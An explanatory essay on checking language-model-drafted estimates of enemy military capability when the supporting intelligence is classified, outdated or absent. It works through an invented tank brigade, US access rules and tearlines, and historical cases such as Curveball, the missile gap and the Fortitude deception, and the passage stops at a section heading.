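# Checking AI-drafted estimates of enemy forces when the sources are classified, dated or missing

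## Enemy capability estimates and what it takes to check one

A capability estimate is a judgment of what an enemy force can do, such as how many tanks a brigade can put on the road, how far its artillery reaches or how soon it could attack. Military staffs write these estimates before and during operations, and commanders use them to decide where to place their own troops. Hardly anyone who uses an estimate has seen the force it describes. For this reason, *AI and expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, treats all intelligence as delegation. A planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so an intelligence service photographs them from space, intercepts messages about them or recruits someone who has access.

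Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, now write some intelligence reports. They write quickly and fluently, but someone still has to decide whether the reports are sound, and the evidence needed to do so may be classified, out of date or missing.

Most capability estimates are based on an order of battle, a record of the enemy's units. In the U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01.3* (2021), a manual on studying the enemy and the ground before an operation, the term covers the "identification, strength, command structure, and disposition" of a force's people, units and equipment. Disposition means where units are and where they are moving. An order of battle might record that a brigade has 94 tanks, but it takes a good deal of inference to get from that entry to a capability estimate, such as that the brigade could attack on Thursday.

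The Army counts an actor as a threat only if it has both the capability and the intent to do harm, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. A brigade able to attack within three days may stay in its barracks for ten years. Events therefore rarely settle whether a capability estimate was right. If no attack comes, the brigade may have been unable to attack, or its government may not have wanted one. However, the same manual treats a build-up of units in one area as a sign of the enemy's objectives, and a peacetime change in strength as a possible sign of changed intentions. A drafter can therefore go from "can attack" to "is preparing to attack" based on one photograph, so a checker should check that verb carefully.

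According to the U.S. Army, the consequences of a bad evaluation include being surprised by capabilities that the intelligence staff had not accounted for and spending time and effort planning against capabilities that do not exist. A checker who rejects every doubtful estimate therefore risks leaving out a real capability.

### What an estimate asserts

A typical estimate of a single unit contains half a dozen assertions, which may all appear in one sentence but rest on different kinds of reporting.

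| Assertion | Reporting it usually rests on | What that reporting tends to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit identity | Intercepted radio traffic, captured documents, vehicle markings | Whether the whole unit is there or a detachment |
| Location | Satellite and drone images, radio direction-finding, patrol reports | Where the unit went afterwards |
| Strength | Counts from images, compared with the unit's full establishment | Vehicles under cover, lent out or faked |
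| Readiness | Intercepts about repairs, agents' reports, observed exercises | Crew skill and morale |
| Supply | Images of depots and railheads, intercepts, agents' reports | Whether the right ammunition and parts arrived |
| Time needed to attack | Inference from all of the above, plus doctrine and past exercises | Often the whole question, since no report may address it |

Army analysts estimate a unit's strength by comparing what it should have under its own doctrine with what it has on hand, so an error in either number makes the estimate wrong. Readiness is harder to judge. The manual warns that large numbers do not make a unit effective in combat, because experience, morale, leadership and the replacement of losses also matter. Supply problems can invalidate the other estimates. In one of the manual's examples, an enemy is short of armor-piercing rounds for its 120-millimeter tank guns,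 which a count of its tanks would not reveal.

The time needed to attack comes last because it depends on everything else. It is also the figure a commander most wants.

### An invented brigade

The following estimate is invented, as are all the details behind it.

> The enemy tank brigade has 70 to 80 of its 94 tanks working and is able to attack within 72 hours (moderate confidence).

"Moderate confidence" describes how well founded the drafter considers the judgment, not how likely the brigade is to attack. The sentence is a machine-drafted estimate because a language model wrote it, and it would still be one if an officer had tidied the wording. The estimate has five supports.

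- A satellite image, five weeks old, shows 83 tanks in the brigade's vehicle park.
- In an intercepted call from last week, two repair officers mention about eight tanks waiting for engines. The intercept sits in a compartment, a set of classified information open only to people specially admitted to it.
- An agent reports that fuel and ammunition have reached the brigade. The report carries an originator control, so the agency that produced it must consent before anyone passes it on.
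- A regional news site has carried an item about the brigade's return from an exercise.
- The draft assumes, without saying so, that a brigade of this army needs no more than three days to get from its barracks into an attack.

The estimate of "70 to 80" tanks comes from subtracting eight broken tanks from the 83 in the photograph, which leaves 75, and allowing a few either way for error. But the 83 is five weeks old and the eight is a week old, and nobody knows whether the broken tanks were among those photographed. The other 11 of the brigade's 94 tanks do not appear in the image and may be in sheds, in a workshop or with another unit. These problems don't make the estimate wrong, but a reader who has only the sentence stating it cannot see them or how the figure was calculated. The 72 hours have even less evidence behind them than the tank count.

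### Who checks, and with what

The checker is the person who must decide whether an estimate is sound before anyone uses it. For the invented brigade, any of several people could be the checker.

A brigade intelligence officer, the S-2 in American usage, may have a few hours and a set of files to work with. In a U.S. Army example, an S-2 goes through the files on an area before a planned show of force and concludes that two enemy brigades have the equipment, organization and training to attack or defend against the friendly brigade. Much of an S-2's material comes from elsewhere, since higher agencies build some of the models of how an enemy fights. The history part of such a file is supposed to include the original sources behind its briefings and papers. A checker needs those sources, but they may be missing if no one kept the file up to date.

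A joint staff planner has more time and usually sees more, but has many units to consider and may give this brigade only a line in a table. An allied officer, whose own soldiers may be opposite the brigade, may be unable to read most of the American reporting about it. The commander has the authority to act on the estimate but the least time to question it. Even a senior officer must be admitted to a compartment before reading the reporting in it.

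### Tracing a claim, and what it costs

The obvious way to check a claim is to trace it back to the report it rests on and read that report. For the tank count, this means opening the image and counting the tanks. Tracing takes time, access and skill. A trained imagery analyst with the right access might confirm the 83 tanks in a morning. An infantry officer with the same access might be unable to tell a tank from a decoy, and without access even the analyst can't check the count.

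Tracing a claim to its source shows whether the draft matches the report, but not whether the report is true. Suppose the S-2 obtains the agent's report and finds that it does mention fuel and ammunition. The agent may still have repeated a rumor or lied. To find out, the S-2 would need the agent's record and some independent evidence, both of which are probably harder to get than the report.

Faster drafting does little to make checking easier. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, describes analysts who receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sourcing or for approval. The article gives no measurements, so the contrast is an informed impression, but it is plausible because faster drafting does not give anyone access to compartmented intelligence.

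Another opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, points out that finished intelligence documents usually leave out the rival hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases she weighed, a problem that long predates language models. The article suggests that well-designed AI tools could record these steps as the work proceeds and give the reader a searchable log along with the conclusion. Such a log would make some checking much easier, but it would not give the reader access to a classified report or make up for one that nobody wrote.

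Three different barriers can stop a checker who tries to trace the brigade estimate.

**The report exists, but the checker cannot read it.** The intercept and the agent's report are examples. Somebody can read them, so the claim can be checked in principle, but the checker has to reach that person or get a version at a lower classification.

**The report exists but is old.** The S-2 may be able to open the satellite image and correctly count 83 tanks, but the image shows the brigade as it was five weeks ago. Since more access to that image won't help, the S-2 needs a newer one or some way to judge how much a tank brigade changes in five weeks.

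**No source has timed this brigade's move from barracks to attack.** The 72-hour estimate rests on an assumption about the enemy army in general, so even a checker with full clearance would find no report to check it against. Unless someone collects new evidence, the drafter has to weaken the claim.

The press item has none of these barriers. It is recent and anyone can read it, so it is the easiest of the five supports to trace. It is also perhaps the least useful, because it contains nothing about how the crews performed in the exercise or where the reporter got the story.

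The barriers can be hard for a checker to tell apart. An allied officer who asks what supports the 72 hours, and hears that the sourcing is not releasable, may reasonably suppose that there is a secret report, though in the invented case there is none. More than one barrier can also apply at once. A reader who cannot open the agent's report may not know its date, and then cannot tell whether the fuel arrived last week or last winter.

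### How a language model drafts an estimate

A model can draft in two quite different ways, and tracing depends heavily on which one produced the text.

A language model can write an estimate from its training alone. Training adjusts a vast set of internal numbers until the model becomes good at predicting the next piece of a text. The result is a blend of everything the model processed, with no dependable record of which document contributed which fact. When asked about an enemy tank brigade, the model continues the text with words that are likely given that blend. Military writing contains phrases like "70 to 80 of its 94 tanks", so a model can produce one without any image or intercept behind it. The figure may be right, but a checker has no report to go back to, and the answer cannot reflect anything that happened after the model was last trained.

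The other way is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives documents found by a search and writes its answer from them. The steps are simple:

1. An officer asks for an estimate of the brigade.
2. A search program looks through a store of reports for passages that match the request.
3. The system places the best matches in the model's input, together with the question.
4. The model writes the estimate, often with references to the passages.

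This is a large improvement for a checker, who now has references to follow and may get reporting from this morning. But the search can return only what the store holds. The model can put the five-week-old count and last week's phone call into one sentence in the present tense. And where the retrieved passages contain nothing on a point, the model may fill the gap from its training, in the same tone as the rest. If the invented estimate were produced this way, the first four supports would be retrieved documents and the 72 hours would come from the model's training.

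Human analysts, like AI models, leave assumptions unstated. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Analysis* (2020) includes a "key assumptions check" to address this. But a checker can also ask an analyst which report she relied on for a figure. A model asked the same question generates new text, which may not match what shaped its first answer. A system log of the retrieved passages is better evidence than the model's own account.

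Good prose makes all this harder to notice. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that machine-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. It also warns that generative models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong.

### Who drafts this way now

On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told an audience in Washington that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said the agency will also build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. They will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, but "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He expects officers to manage teams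 of AI agents within a decade.

Other outlets put the first point more strongly. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the report was written with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Neither quotes Ellis using such words. Semafor says the co-workers will arrive within two years, while The Decoder says over the next few years. "Without human involvement" could mean that nobody edited the text, chose the sources, or reviewed the report before it went out, and the difference matters a great deal to a checker. None of the three accounts gives the report's subject, which may have been an enemy force or something else, such as semiconductors, so the report is not evidence that the CIA has let a model write a capability estimate.

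The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarize large volumes of public material and answer analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief. In the same article, Ellis is reported as saying that analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. The article also lists four open questions from him, including how to source AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to place in a machine-generated insight.

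Senior officials are pressing intelligence agencies to adopt AI tools. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the agencies to buy AI faster (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). That month, the CIA's director promised to "take smart risks" and correct course along the way (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He did not mention machine-drafted estimates, and he insisted that good intelligence will always need human judgment.

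The military system closest to this subject is a database called MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon with intelligence on foreign militaries, is replacing its old repository with MARS. Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the old system could not meet current needs. MARS has an Order of Battle module, and its machine learning sifts data to spare analysts routine work, according to AFCEA's *DIA Poised to Release Next MARS Program Product*. The project has run late. In October 2024 officials were still waiting for approval to put it on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). Its program manager later expected full operation in early 2026, according to Defense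 Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. Sorting records differs from drafting judgments about them, but a drafting model could retrieve from such a database and would then carry over any error in its entries.

American forces have also used AI in combat. The Cipher Brief credits it with combining targeting data in support of strikes on roughly 13,000 targets in Iran during a 38-day air campaign. This too is only indirect evidence about capability estimates, because targeting is mostly a matter of finding where something is now, not judging what a whole force could do next.

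Evidence about China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes largely from patents, purchasing records and articles by its researchers. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future analyzed these sources in *Artificial Eyes* and judges that the PLA has designed generative AI tools for intelligence work and has probably bought some, including a system for open sources built on models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. The company could not say how far the PLA will go in using such tools, and it warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate. The patent applications cover tasks such as writing open-source reports, processing satellite images and extracting events from text, which could contribute to a capability estimate but do not amount to one.

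A patent application filed in December 2024 by a state-owned defense research institute proposes training a military model on agents' reports, intercepts and satellite data as well as public material. Such a model could write from secret reporting without citing it, and even a fully cleared officer would have trouble tracing a sentence to its source. In a November 2023 article that Recorded Future summarizes, Chinese military researchers noted how difficult it is to train models on state secrets and called for technology to make AI-generated content traceable. Researchers who had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use wrote in June 2024 that current models state falsehoods too often to be used directly on open-source intelligence.

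## How clearances, compartments and originator control decide who may read the evidence

To read the intercepted call and the agent's report behind the invented brigade estimate, a checker must meet the rules on who may see US intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets many of those rules in numbered directives. There are six conditions for access, and a checker who fails any of them cannot read a report.

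### Six conditions for reading a report

A clearance is the government's decision to trust a person with secrets up to a certain level, which in the United States is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Under ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), officials may classify intelligence only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "identifiable or describable damage to national security". If they seriously doubt which level is right, they must choose the lower one. They also mark each paragraph separately, so a reader can see which parts of a report are sensitive. Classification normally ends after 25 years, which is too late to help an S-2.

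To read a classified report, a person must have both a high enough clearance and a need to know, meaning that their job requires that particular report. A naval analyst with a Top Secret clearance, for example, has no reason to read about tank engines. The need-to-know requirement limits how much any one spy or careless reader can give away.

The intercept about the eight broken tanks is in a compartment because it reveals how the Americans learned of them. If the two repair officers found out that someone was listening, they would change phones, and the Americans would lose every later call. The compartment protects the method of collection more than the fact about the tanks, which the enemy already knows.

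The agent's report carries an originator control for a similar reason. Perhaps only three people in the enemy's supply service knew that the fuel had arrived, and a report giving the date and the depot would point to one of them. The agency that runs the agent decides who may read the report because it knows which details are dangerous, which other readers usually don't. For classified intelligence created since 28 June 2010, the agency has this right only if it marks the report. Older reports generally need its consent even without the marking.

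Release markings determine whether an ally may read a report. NOFORN keeps it from all foreigners, REL TO names the countries that may have it, and DISPLAY ONLY lets a foreign officer view it without keeping a copy. RELIDO leaves the choice to a disclosure official. American agencies must put a release marking on every classified analytic product they distribute. The agencies can't control who reads a document in an allied ministry, and some of the information may have come from another government that set its own conditions.

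The last condition is physical access to the report. Agencies keep material of different classifications on separate computer networks, and people read compartmented reports in guarded rooms where they may not bring a phone. These measures make a report harder to copy or steal, but an S-2 in a field headquarters may have every permission she needs and still be two hours' drive from a terminal that can show her the intercept.

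These restrictions protect future evidence. A checker who exposed the agent while confirming the fuel delivery would get no report on the next delivery, and the agent might be shot. But the restrictions also make estimates harder to check, especially when a draft mixes sources. Control markings normally follow information into any new document, so a sentence that combines a photograph, an intercept and an agent's report can take on the restrictions of all three.

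### Tracing the intercept

Suppose the checker is the brigade S-2, who has a Top Secret clearance but no access to the intercept's compartment. ODNI's *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information Within the Intelligence Community* (2009), usually called Directive 501, sets the rules for her search. It is still on ODNI's published list, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

The agencies hold intelligence as stewards of a national asset, and the directive gives them a "responsibility to provide" it. They must let intelligence staff elsewhere in the government find out what exists and retrieve as much of it as possible automatically, and they must presume that staff who ask for a report need it. The staff, in turn, have a duty to look for relevant reports and request them. An agency can refuse a request, but it must give reasons.

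Only a fairly small group can use these rights. They must be US persons who work for or on behalf of an intelligence agency, hold the right clearance and need the information for their work, and the agency's head must have identified them as authorized. An allied officer cannot qualify. A commander or an operations planner normally would not, although either may be about to act on the estimate. Even the S-2 qualifies only if Army intelligence has put her on its list, and we assume here that it has.

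Her first step is discovery, the directive's term for learning that a report exists but not necessarily what is in it. A search on the brigade might return an entry with a date, a subject and instructions for requesting the text. From that entry alone, she could confirm that the intercept is real and a week old. However, an agency head can exempt a report from discovery if confirming its existence would endanger a source. The search then returns nothing, as it would for the 72 hours, which no report supports, or for a citation that a language model had made up.

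If the entry appears, the S-2 writes to the steward, the senior official responsible for that kind of collection, and explains her role and why she needs the text. She can read some reports at once because the steward has approved them in advance. For the rest, the steward must weigh the risk to sources and methods against the risk that refusing will harm the mission or leave a mistaken judgment uncorrected. To refuse, the steward needs specific facts showing that the risk of sharing significantly outweighs the S-2's need, unless a law or court order forbids sharing.

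Under ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), review boards of senior officers handle the dispute if the steward refuses. The agencies clear these officers to see nearly everything.

| Step after the request | Deadline in business days |
|---|---|
| The steward explains the refusal in writing | 10 |
| The S-2's board consults her and decides whether to dispute it | 5 |
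| Her board and the steward's board try to settle the matter | 7 |
| The boards send an unsettled dispute up to ODNI | 3 |
| An ODNI review group completes the file and passes it to the Director | 15 |
| The Director decides | None |

The deadlines add up to 40 business days, or eight weeks, before the Director starts to consider the case, compared with the 72 hours in the invented estimate. The S-2 can ask for faster treatment when lives are at stake or a decision can't wait. The boards must then make "every effort" to hurry, but they have no fixed deadline. They can also decide to give her only part of the text, or a version without the sensitive details. Board members can usually see reports that agencies have exempted from discovery and can request them for a named colleague, so an S-2 whose search finds nothing can still ask a board member.

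Real requests may take more or less time than these deadlines allow. The boards must record every request and its outcome, and they report numbers and timelines to ODNI when it asks. The rules don't oblige anyone to publish those figures, and the directives contain no figures on refusals, delays or over-classification. ODNI treats over-classification as a risk. It requires training against it and yearly self-inspections, and it expects readers to challenge markings they believe are wrong.

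### What a tearline leaves out

The S-2 may not need the original report if she can get a tearline that she is allowed to read and show to others. A tearline gives the substance of a report without the sensitive details about sources and methods, under looser controls and, where possible, at a lower classification. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Directive 209, September 2012) requires a tearline for any report that contains threat information and carries an originator control.

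The agent's report probably meets that test. The brigade estimate does not, because the directive exempts finished products that draw on all kinds of sources. The S-2 can still request a tearline for the estimate if she says who will read it and why. A routine request generally takes up to seven days, but the agency must answer within 24 hours if there is an immediate threat to Americans or the United States. She may suggest wording, but the originating agency has to approve it.

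The tearline of the agent's report might read:

> The enemy tank brigade has received fuel and ammunition.

Suppose the full report adds that the agent is a clerk at the railhead, that he saw the fuel wagons himself but heard about the ammunition from a driver, and that he exaggerated a report last year. The tearline has to omit his job, which could identify him. Its writer could reword and keep the facts that the ammunition claim is hearsay and that the agent has exaggerated before, but a cautious writer may remove them too. Everything in the tearline then matches the full report, but a reader will trust the claim about ammunition as much as the claim about fuel.

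The rules do prevent a tearline from strengthening a claim. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, the current Directive 208, requires the facts, judgments, confidence levels and words of probability in a sanitized version to be consistent with those in the original, so "moderate confidence" can't become "high confidence" in the version for a wider audience. But the reader may still not learn why the confidence was only moderate. The directive also helps checkers get access to the evidence, because analysts should use the report with the lowest classification when reports at several levels contain similar information of similar credibility.

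ODNI's Directive 209 requires a label for the source's credibility on tearlines of unevaluated reports about threats inside the United States, but not for a report on a foreign tank brigade. Agencies must still tell the recipients of any tearline if they change their view of the source's credibility. That update could matter more to the S-2 than the original wording.

A reader may not know that a fuller version exists. In the 2008 text of Directive 208, ODNI encouraged writers to note when people with the right clearance could get a fuller version, but the current text has no such line. This matters most to the allied officer, who has no rights under Directive 501 and may depend entirely on what American officials choose to release. In Directive 208, ODNI asks agencies to give priority, when appropriate, to sharing with NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States,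 Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### The report, the source and the doubts

When a checker can't trace a claim, it helps to ask what information is missing, because different information allows different checks. If the S-2 has the agent's report, she can see whether the draft misquotes it. If she knows who the agent is, she can judge whether he was in a position to know about the ammunition and what he might gain by lying. If she knows that his handlers doubt him, she can decide how far to rely on him.

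Agencies can release a report, details about its source and warnings about that source's reliability separately. A warning that a source has exaggerated before usually identifies nobody, so it may be the easiest to pass on. A reader can also have the full report and know nothing about its source. Many American analysts who relied on an Iraqi code-named Curveball were in that position.

### Curveball

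Curveball was a chemical engineer who had fled to Germany. By 2000 he was telling the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. The Germans gave his information to the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which collects intelligence from people, and that service passed it to the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Pentagon service distributed almost 100 of his reports to analysts.

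In the memo *CURVEBALL Background*, Jacoby (2005), the DIA's director, describes how Defense HUMINT had no direct contact with Curveball. The Germans claimed that he would refuse to speak to Americans, and Defense HUMINT sent questions through an intermediary and published the replies. It considered itself a "conduit" and did not try to find out whether he was telling the truth. It left that to the analysts, who could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had seen what he described.

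One American, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, did meet Curveball in May 2000. The employee noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Early in 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they couldn't find him. The CIA's weapons analysts learned of this, but nobody shared these operational messages with analysts outside the CIA. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behavior was typical of a fabricator.

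That autumn, a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the German service. By the division chief's account, the German said that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that his service would deny this officially. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was no big deal, because he assumed that the CIA had plenty of other evidence for the mobile factories and did not know how much depended on Curveball.

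In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. It judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and it attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them, and three other people had supplied one each. Defense HUMINT had declared one of those three a fabricator in May 2002, but it had not recalled his report or attached the warning to it. Analysts had to remember the warning, and by July his information was back in finished intelligence. The estimate also called Curveball "credible". This apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

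At a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002, an operations manager said that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst answered that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst prevailed. The German service refused to certify the information or give the CIA the original transcripts of Curveball's interviews, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile factories to the UN Security Council. Official investigators later found no evidence that CIA leaders had told him about the doubts. The division chief recalls warning the CIA's deputy director before the speech, but the deputy director does not remember it.

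After the invasion, searchers found no mobile weapons factories. The CIA finally questioned Curveball himself in March 2004. He could not explain why satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used. He had also claimed to be present at a fatal accident, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA formally withdrew his reporting that May.

German officials blame the Americans. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, five senior BND officials say they had warned US intelligence that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. Both services had reason to shift the blame, and the claim that he never reported seeing production is hard to reconcile with the American record, in which he says he was on site during a 1998 production run when an accident killed 12 people.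 The concern for his safety was real, though. CIA officers wrote in early 2003 that if anyone exposed him, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed.

Wider access might have helped analysts at other agencies, and it would have let Powell ask better questions, but it might not have prevented the mistake. The CIA's own weapons analysts had the most access to the doubts about Curveball, and they were his strongest defenders. They knew about the hangover, the handling problems and the wall, but his story fitted what they expected of Iraq, which had deceived inspectors before. They speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to fool satellites. I think their expectations contributed more to the mistake than the secrecy did.

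Secrecy did make it easier to mistake one source for several. At the time, readers of most CIA agent reports could not tell from the text whether several reports came from the same source. Allied services that exchange reports without naming their sources can also seem to confirm each other when they are repeating the same person's story. Tearlines carry the same risk, because they leave out whatever would identify the source. Two tearlines about fuel reaching the brigade may both come from the railhead clerk, and neither a language model nor the S-2 could detect that from the wording.

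### The missile gap

In the late 1950s Americans argued about how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union had or would soon have. Much of the evidence was secret, and much did not exist yet. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history released in 2011, dates the agency's first national estimate of Soviet guided missiles to 1954. Alarm began in August 1957, when the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test. A year later Senator John F. Kennedy was speaking publicly of a "missile gap".

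The U-2, a high-flying spy plane, was the best hope of counting the missiles. Its flights over the Soviet Union were secret until the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, so most of the public debate went on without the photographs. The photographs also covered only part of the country. Papers from March and April 1959 in the Eisenhower Foundation's *CIA Tests U-2 Vulnerability to Soviet Fighters* show officials weighing the danger of further flights against the urgent need for pictures of ICBM sites.

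The columnist Joseph Alsop told his readers in 1959 that "classified intelligence" put the Soviet force at up to 1,500 missiles by 1963, compared with 130 American ones. General Curtis LeMay argued that the missiles were in the areas the U-2 had not photographed. *Missile gap*, an unsigned encyclopedia article and a weaker source than the CIA's histories, reports both claims and puts the real number at four. Alsop's readers could not check whether such a document existed or whether he had understood it. LeMay's argument was hard to refute even with full access, because photographs showing no missiles in one place left other places where they might be. The CIA reasoned similarly about Iraq when it took years of fruitless searches as a sign that the mobile factories were well hidden.

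Officials with access were also slow to agree. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, recalls in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that the agencies mostly agreed until about the end of 1959. By then, long pauses and some failures in Soviet testing had convinced him and his CIA colleagues that there was no crash program, and the agencies began to disagree. In February 1960 a group from the military services, the CIA and the National Security Agency met to review the Air Force's evidence for the gap. In April it reported, in a finding the public could not read, that the Soviet test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site, contradicting the national estimate then in force.

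Better photographs from aircraft and satellites eventually corrected the estimates, according to CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* The symposium program in CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* says that estimates from 1961 showed Kennedy the gap was a myth. A draft CIA talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), concedes that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It partly blames the public habit of comparing what the Soviets might be able to build with what the United States was planning to build. That defense is self-interested, but the comparison was poor because it set a capability estimate against a program.

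British intelligence had very similar raw material, if not the same, and produced more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs, but it did poorly on shorter-range missiles for most of the period. The two countries' analysts made different assumptions, which reading the same reports did not correct.

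## When the evidence is old or does not exist

Suppose the brigade S-2 gets everything she asked for (the satellite image, the transcript of the repair officers' call and the handlers' opinion of their agent). She still can't say how many tanks the enemy brigade has today, because the image is five weeks old. She also can't say whether it could attack within 72 hours, because nobody has ever timed it doing so.

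### How a tank count ages

Entries in an order of battle go out of date at different rates. A brigade's name and its place in the chain of command could stay the same for a decade, while its strength can change in a few weeks and its location overnight. A single date at the top of a record therefore gives a checker little idea which entries to distrust.

Strength is the easiest of these to work through in numbers. This example rounds the 83 photographed tanks down to 80 and assumes that each week the brigade loses 2 to 4 percent of its tanks to accidents, serious breakdowns and transfers, and receives zero to five replacements. The brigade and these rates are invented. If it starts a week with N tanks, loses a share l of them and receives r replacements, it ends the week with (1 − l)N + r tanks. Losses of 4 percent with no replacements give the lowest count, and losses of 2 percent with five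 replacements a week give the highest.

| Weeks since the image | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 77 | 83 |
| 2 | 74 | 87 |
| 3 | 71 | 90 |
| 4 | 68 | 93 |
| 5 | 65 | 96 |

After five weeks, one exact count has become a range of 65 to 96 tanks. The brigade's full establishment is 94, so that is the upper limit unless it has received extras. Subtracting the eight tanks that are waiting for engines leaves 57 to 86 in working order, whereas the draft gave 70 to 80. The old count is still useful, because the middle of the range for total tanks is still about 80 and reaching either extreme would take five straight weeks of the same good or bad luck. But a count this old can't support a range as narrow as the draft's.

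Most of the range's width comes from the replacements. With losses at 2 percent, five replacements a week raise the final count from 72 to 96. With no replacements, doubling the losses to 4 percent lowers the count only from 72 to 65. An S-2 who can ask for only one new piece of collection should therefore ask about trains carrying tanks to the brigade rather than the brigade's breakdowns.

A new photograph would bring the range back to a single number, but some delays come from the way evidence is obtained. In South Vietnam, the Americans learned about newly arrived North Vietnamese soldiers partly from those who defected, but soldiers seldom defect in their first week. In *The Vietnam Situation*, the CIA (1967) called some problems of timeliness "inherently insoluble" unless infiltrators began defecting sooner after they arrived.

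### Divisions that never existed

A record can also become wrong because nobody removes old entries. In the spring of 1944, German intelligence was trying to count the Allied divisions in Britain that would soon invade France. The Allies planned to land in Normandy but wanted the Germans to expect the main attack at the Pas-de-Calais, the part of the French coast closest to England. For the deception to keep working after the landings, the Germans had to believe that Normandy was a large diversion and that the main invasion would follow.

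The Allies did not have enough troops to make that believable. According to the University of Sydney's *Double Cross 1944* (2024), they had to appear to have at least 80 army divisions in Britain. At 10,000 to 15,000 men per division, that meant roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million men.

The Germans could check their estimates of Allied forces mainly through reconnaissance flights, spies and intercepted radio signals. The Allies fed false evidence to all three, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*, named after the operation. They released the false picture only in pieces that fitted together and left German analysts to assemble them, which probably made the analysts more attached to the result.

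Many of the pieces came from Juan Pujol, a British double agent whom the Germans took for their best-connected spy in Britain. Pujol invented a network of informants. One was an ex-seaman in Swansea with his own sub-agents in Exeter and Harwich, according to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site. Between 1 January and 6 June 1944, Pujol sent 500 radio messages from London to Madrid, about three a day. From there his reports went to the German high command and to Fremde Heere West, the army office that assessed the western Allies' forces. Its head, Colonel Alexis von Roenne, was convinced that a fictitious British Fourth Army in Scotland was real and would soon move to Kent, according to Back to Normandy's *Alexis Baron von Roenne*.

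Once a false division was in the record, the Germans had little chance of finding evidence that would lead them to remove it. Analysts normally delete a unit when someone sees it destroyed, disbanded or somewhere else, and none of that can happen to a unit that doesn't exist. The best test would have been to fly over its camps. But the German air force had lost much of its ability to do this after its defeat in the Battle of Britain, and the Allies made sure that any crews still flying would see what the deception plan required. The spies' reports, the signals and the photographs all agreed because the same planners had arranged them.

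A German map of 15 May 1944, reproduced in The Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies*, shows a heavy concentration of Allied divisions in southeastern England. The picture was false, but the Normandy landings on 6 June did not expose it, because a division that failed to appear there could be waiting for the main attack. The Allies kept the deception going for more than a month after the landings, and it held back German reserves into July.

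The false count did not make the Germans certain where the attack would come, however. On 5 June a German intelligence brief still put the most probable point of attack anywhere between the Scheldt estuary, in Holland, and Normandy. Roenne also may not have tried very hard to lower the estimate of enemy forces, because he secretly opposed the Nazis, who executed him that October. Back to Normandy nevertheless treats him as honestly fooled.

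The German case suggests asking what evidence would have corrected the invented brigade's tank count if it included tanks that were never there. If ten of the 83 shapes in the photograph were inflatable decoys, neither the repair officers' call nor the agent's report would have revealed them.

### Who belongs in the count

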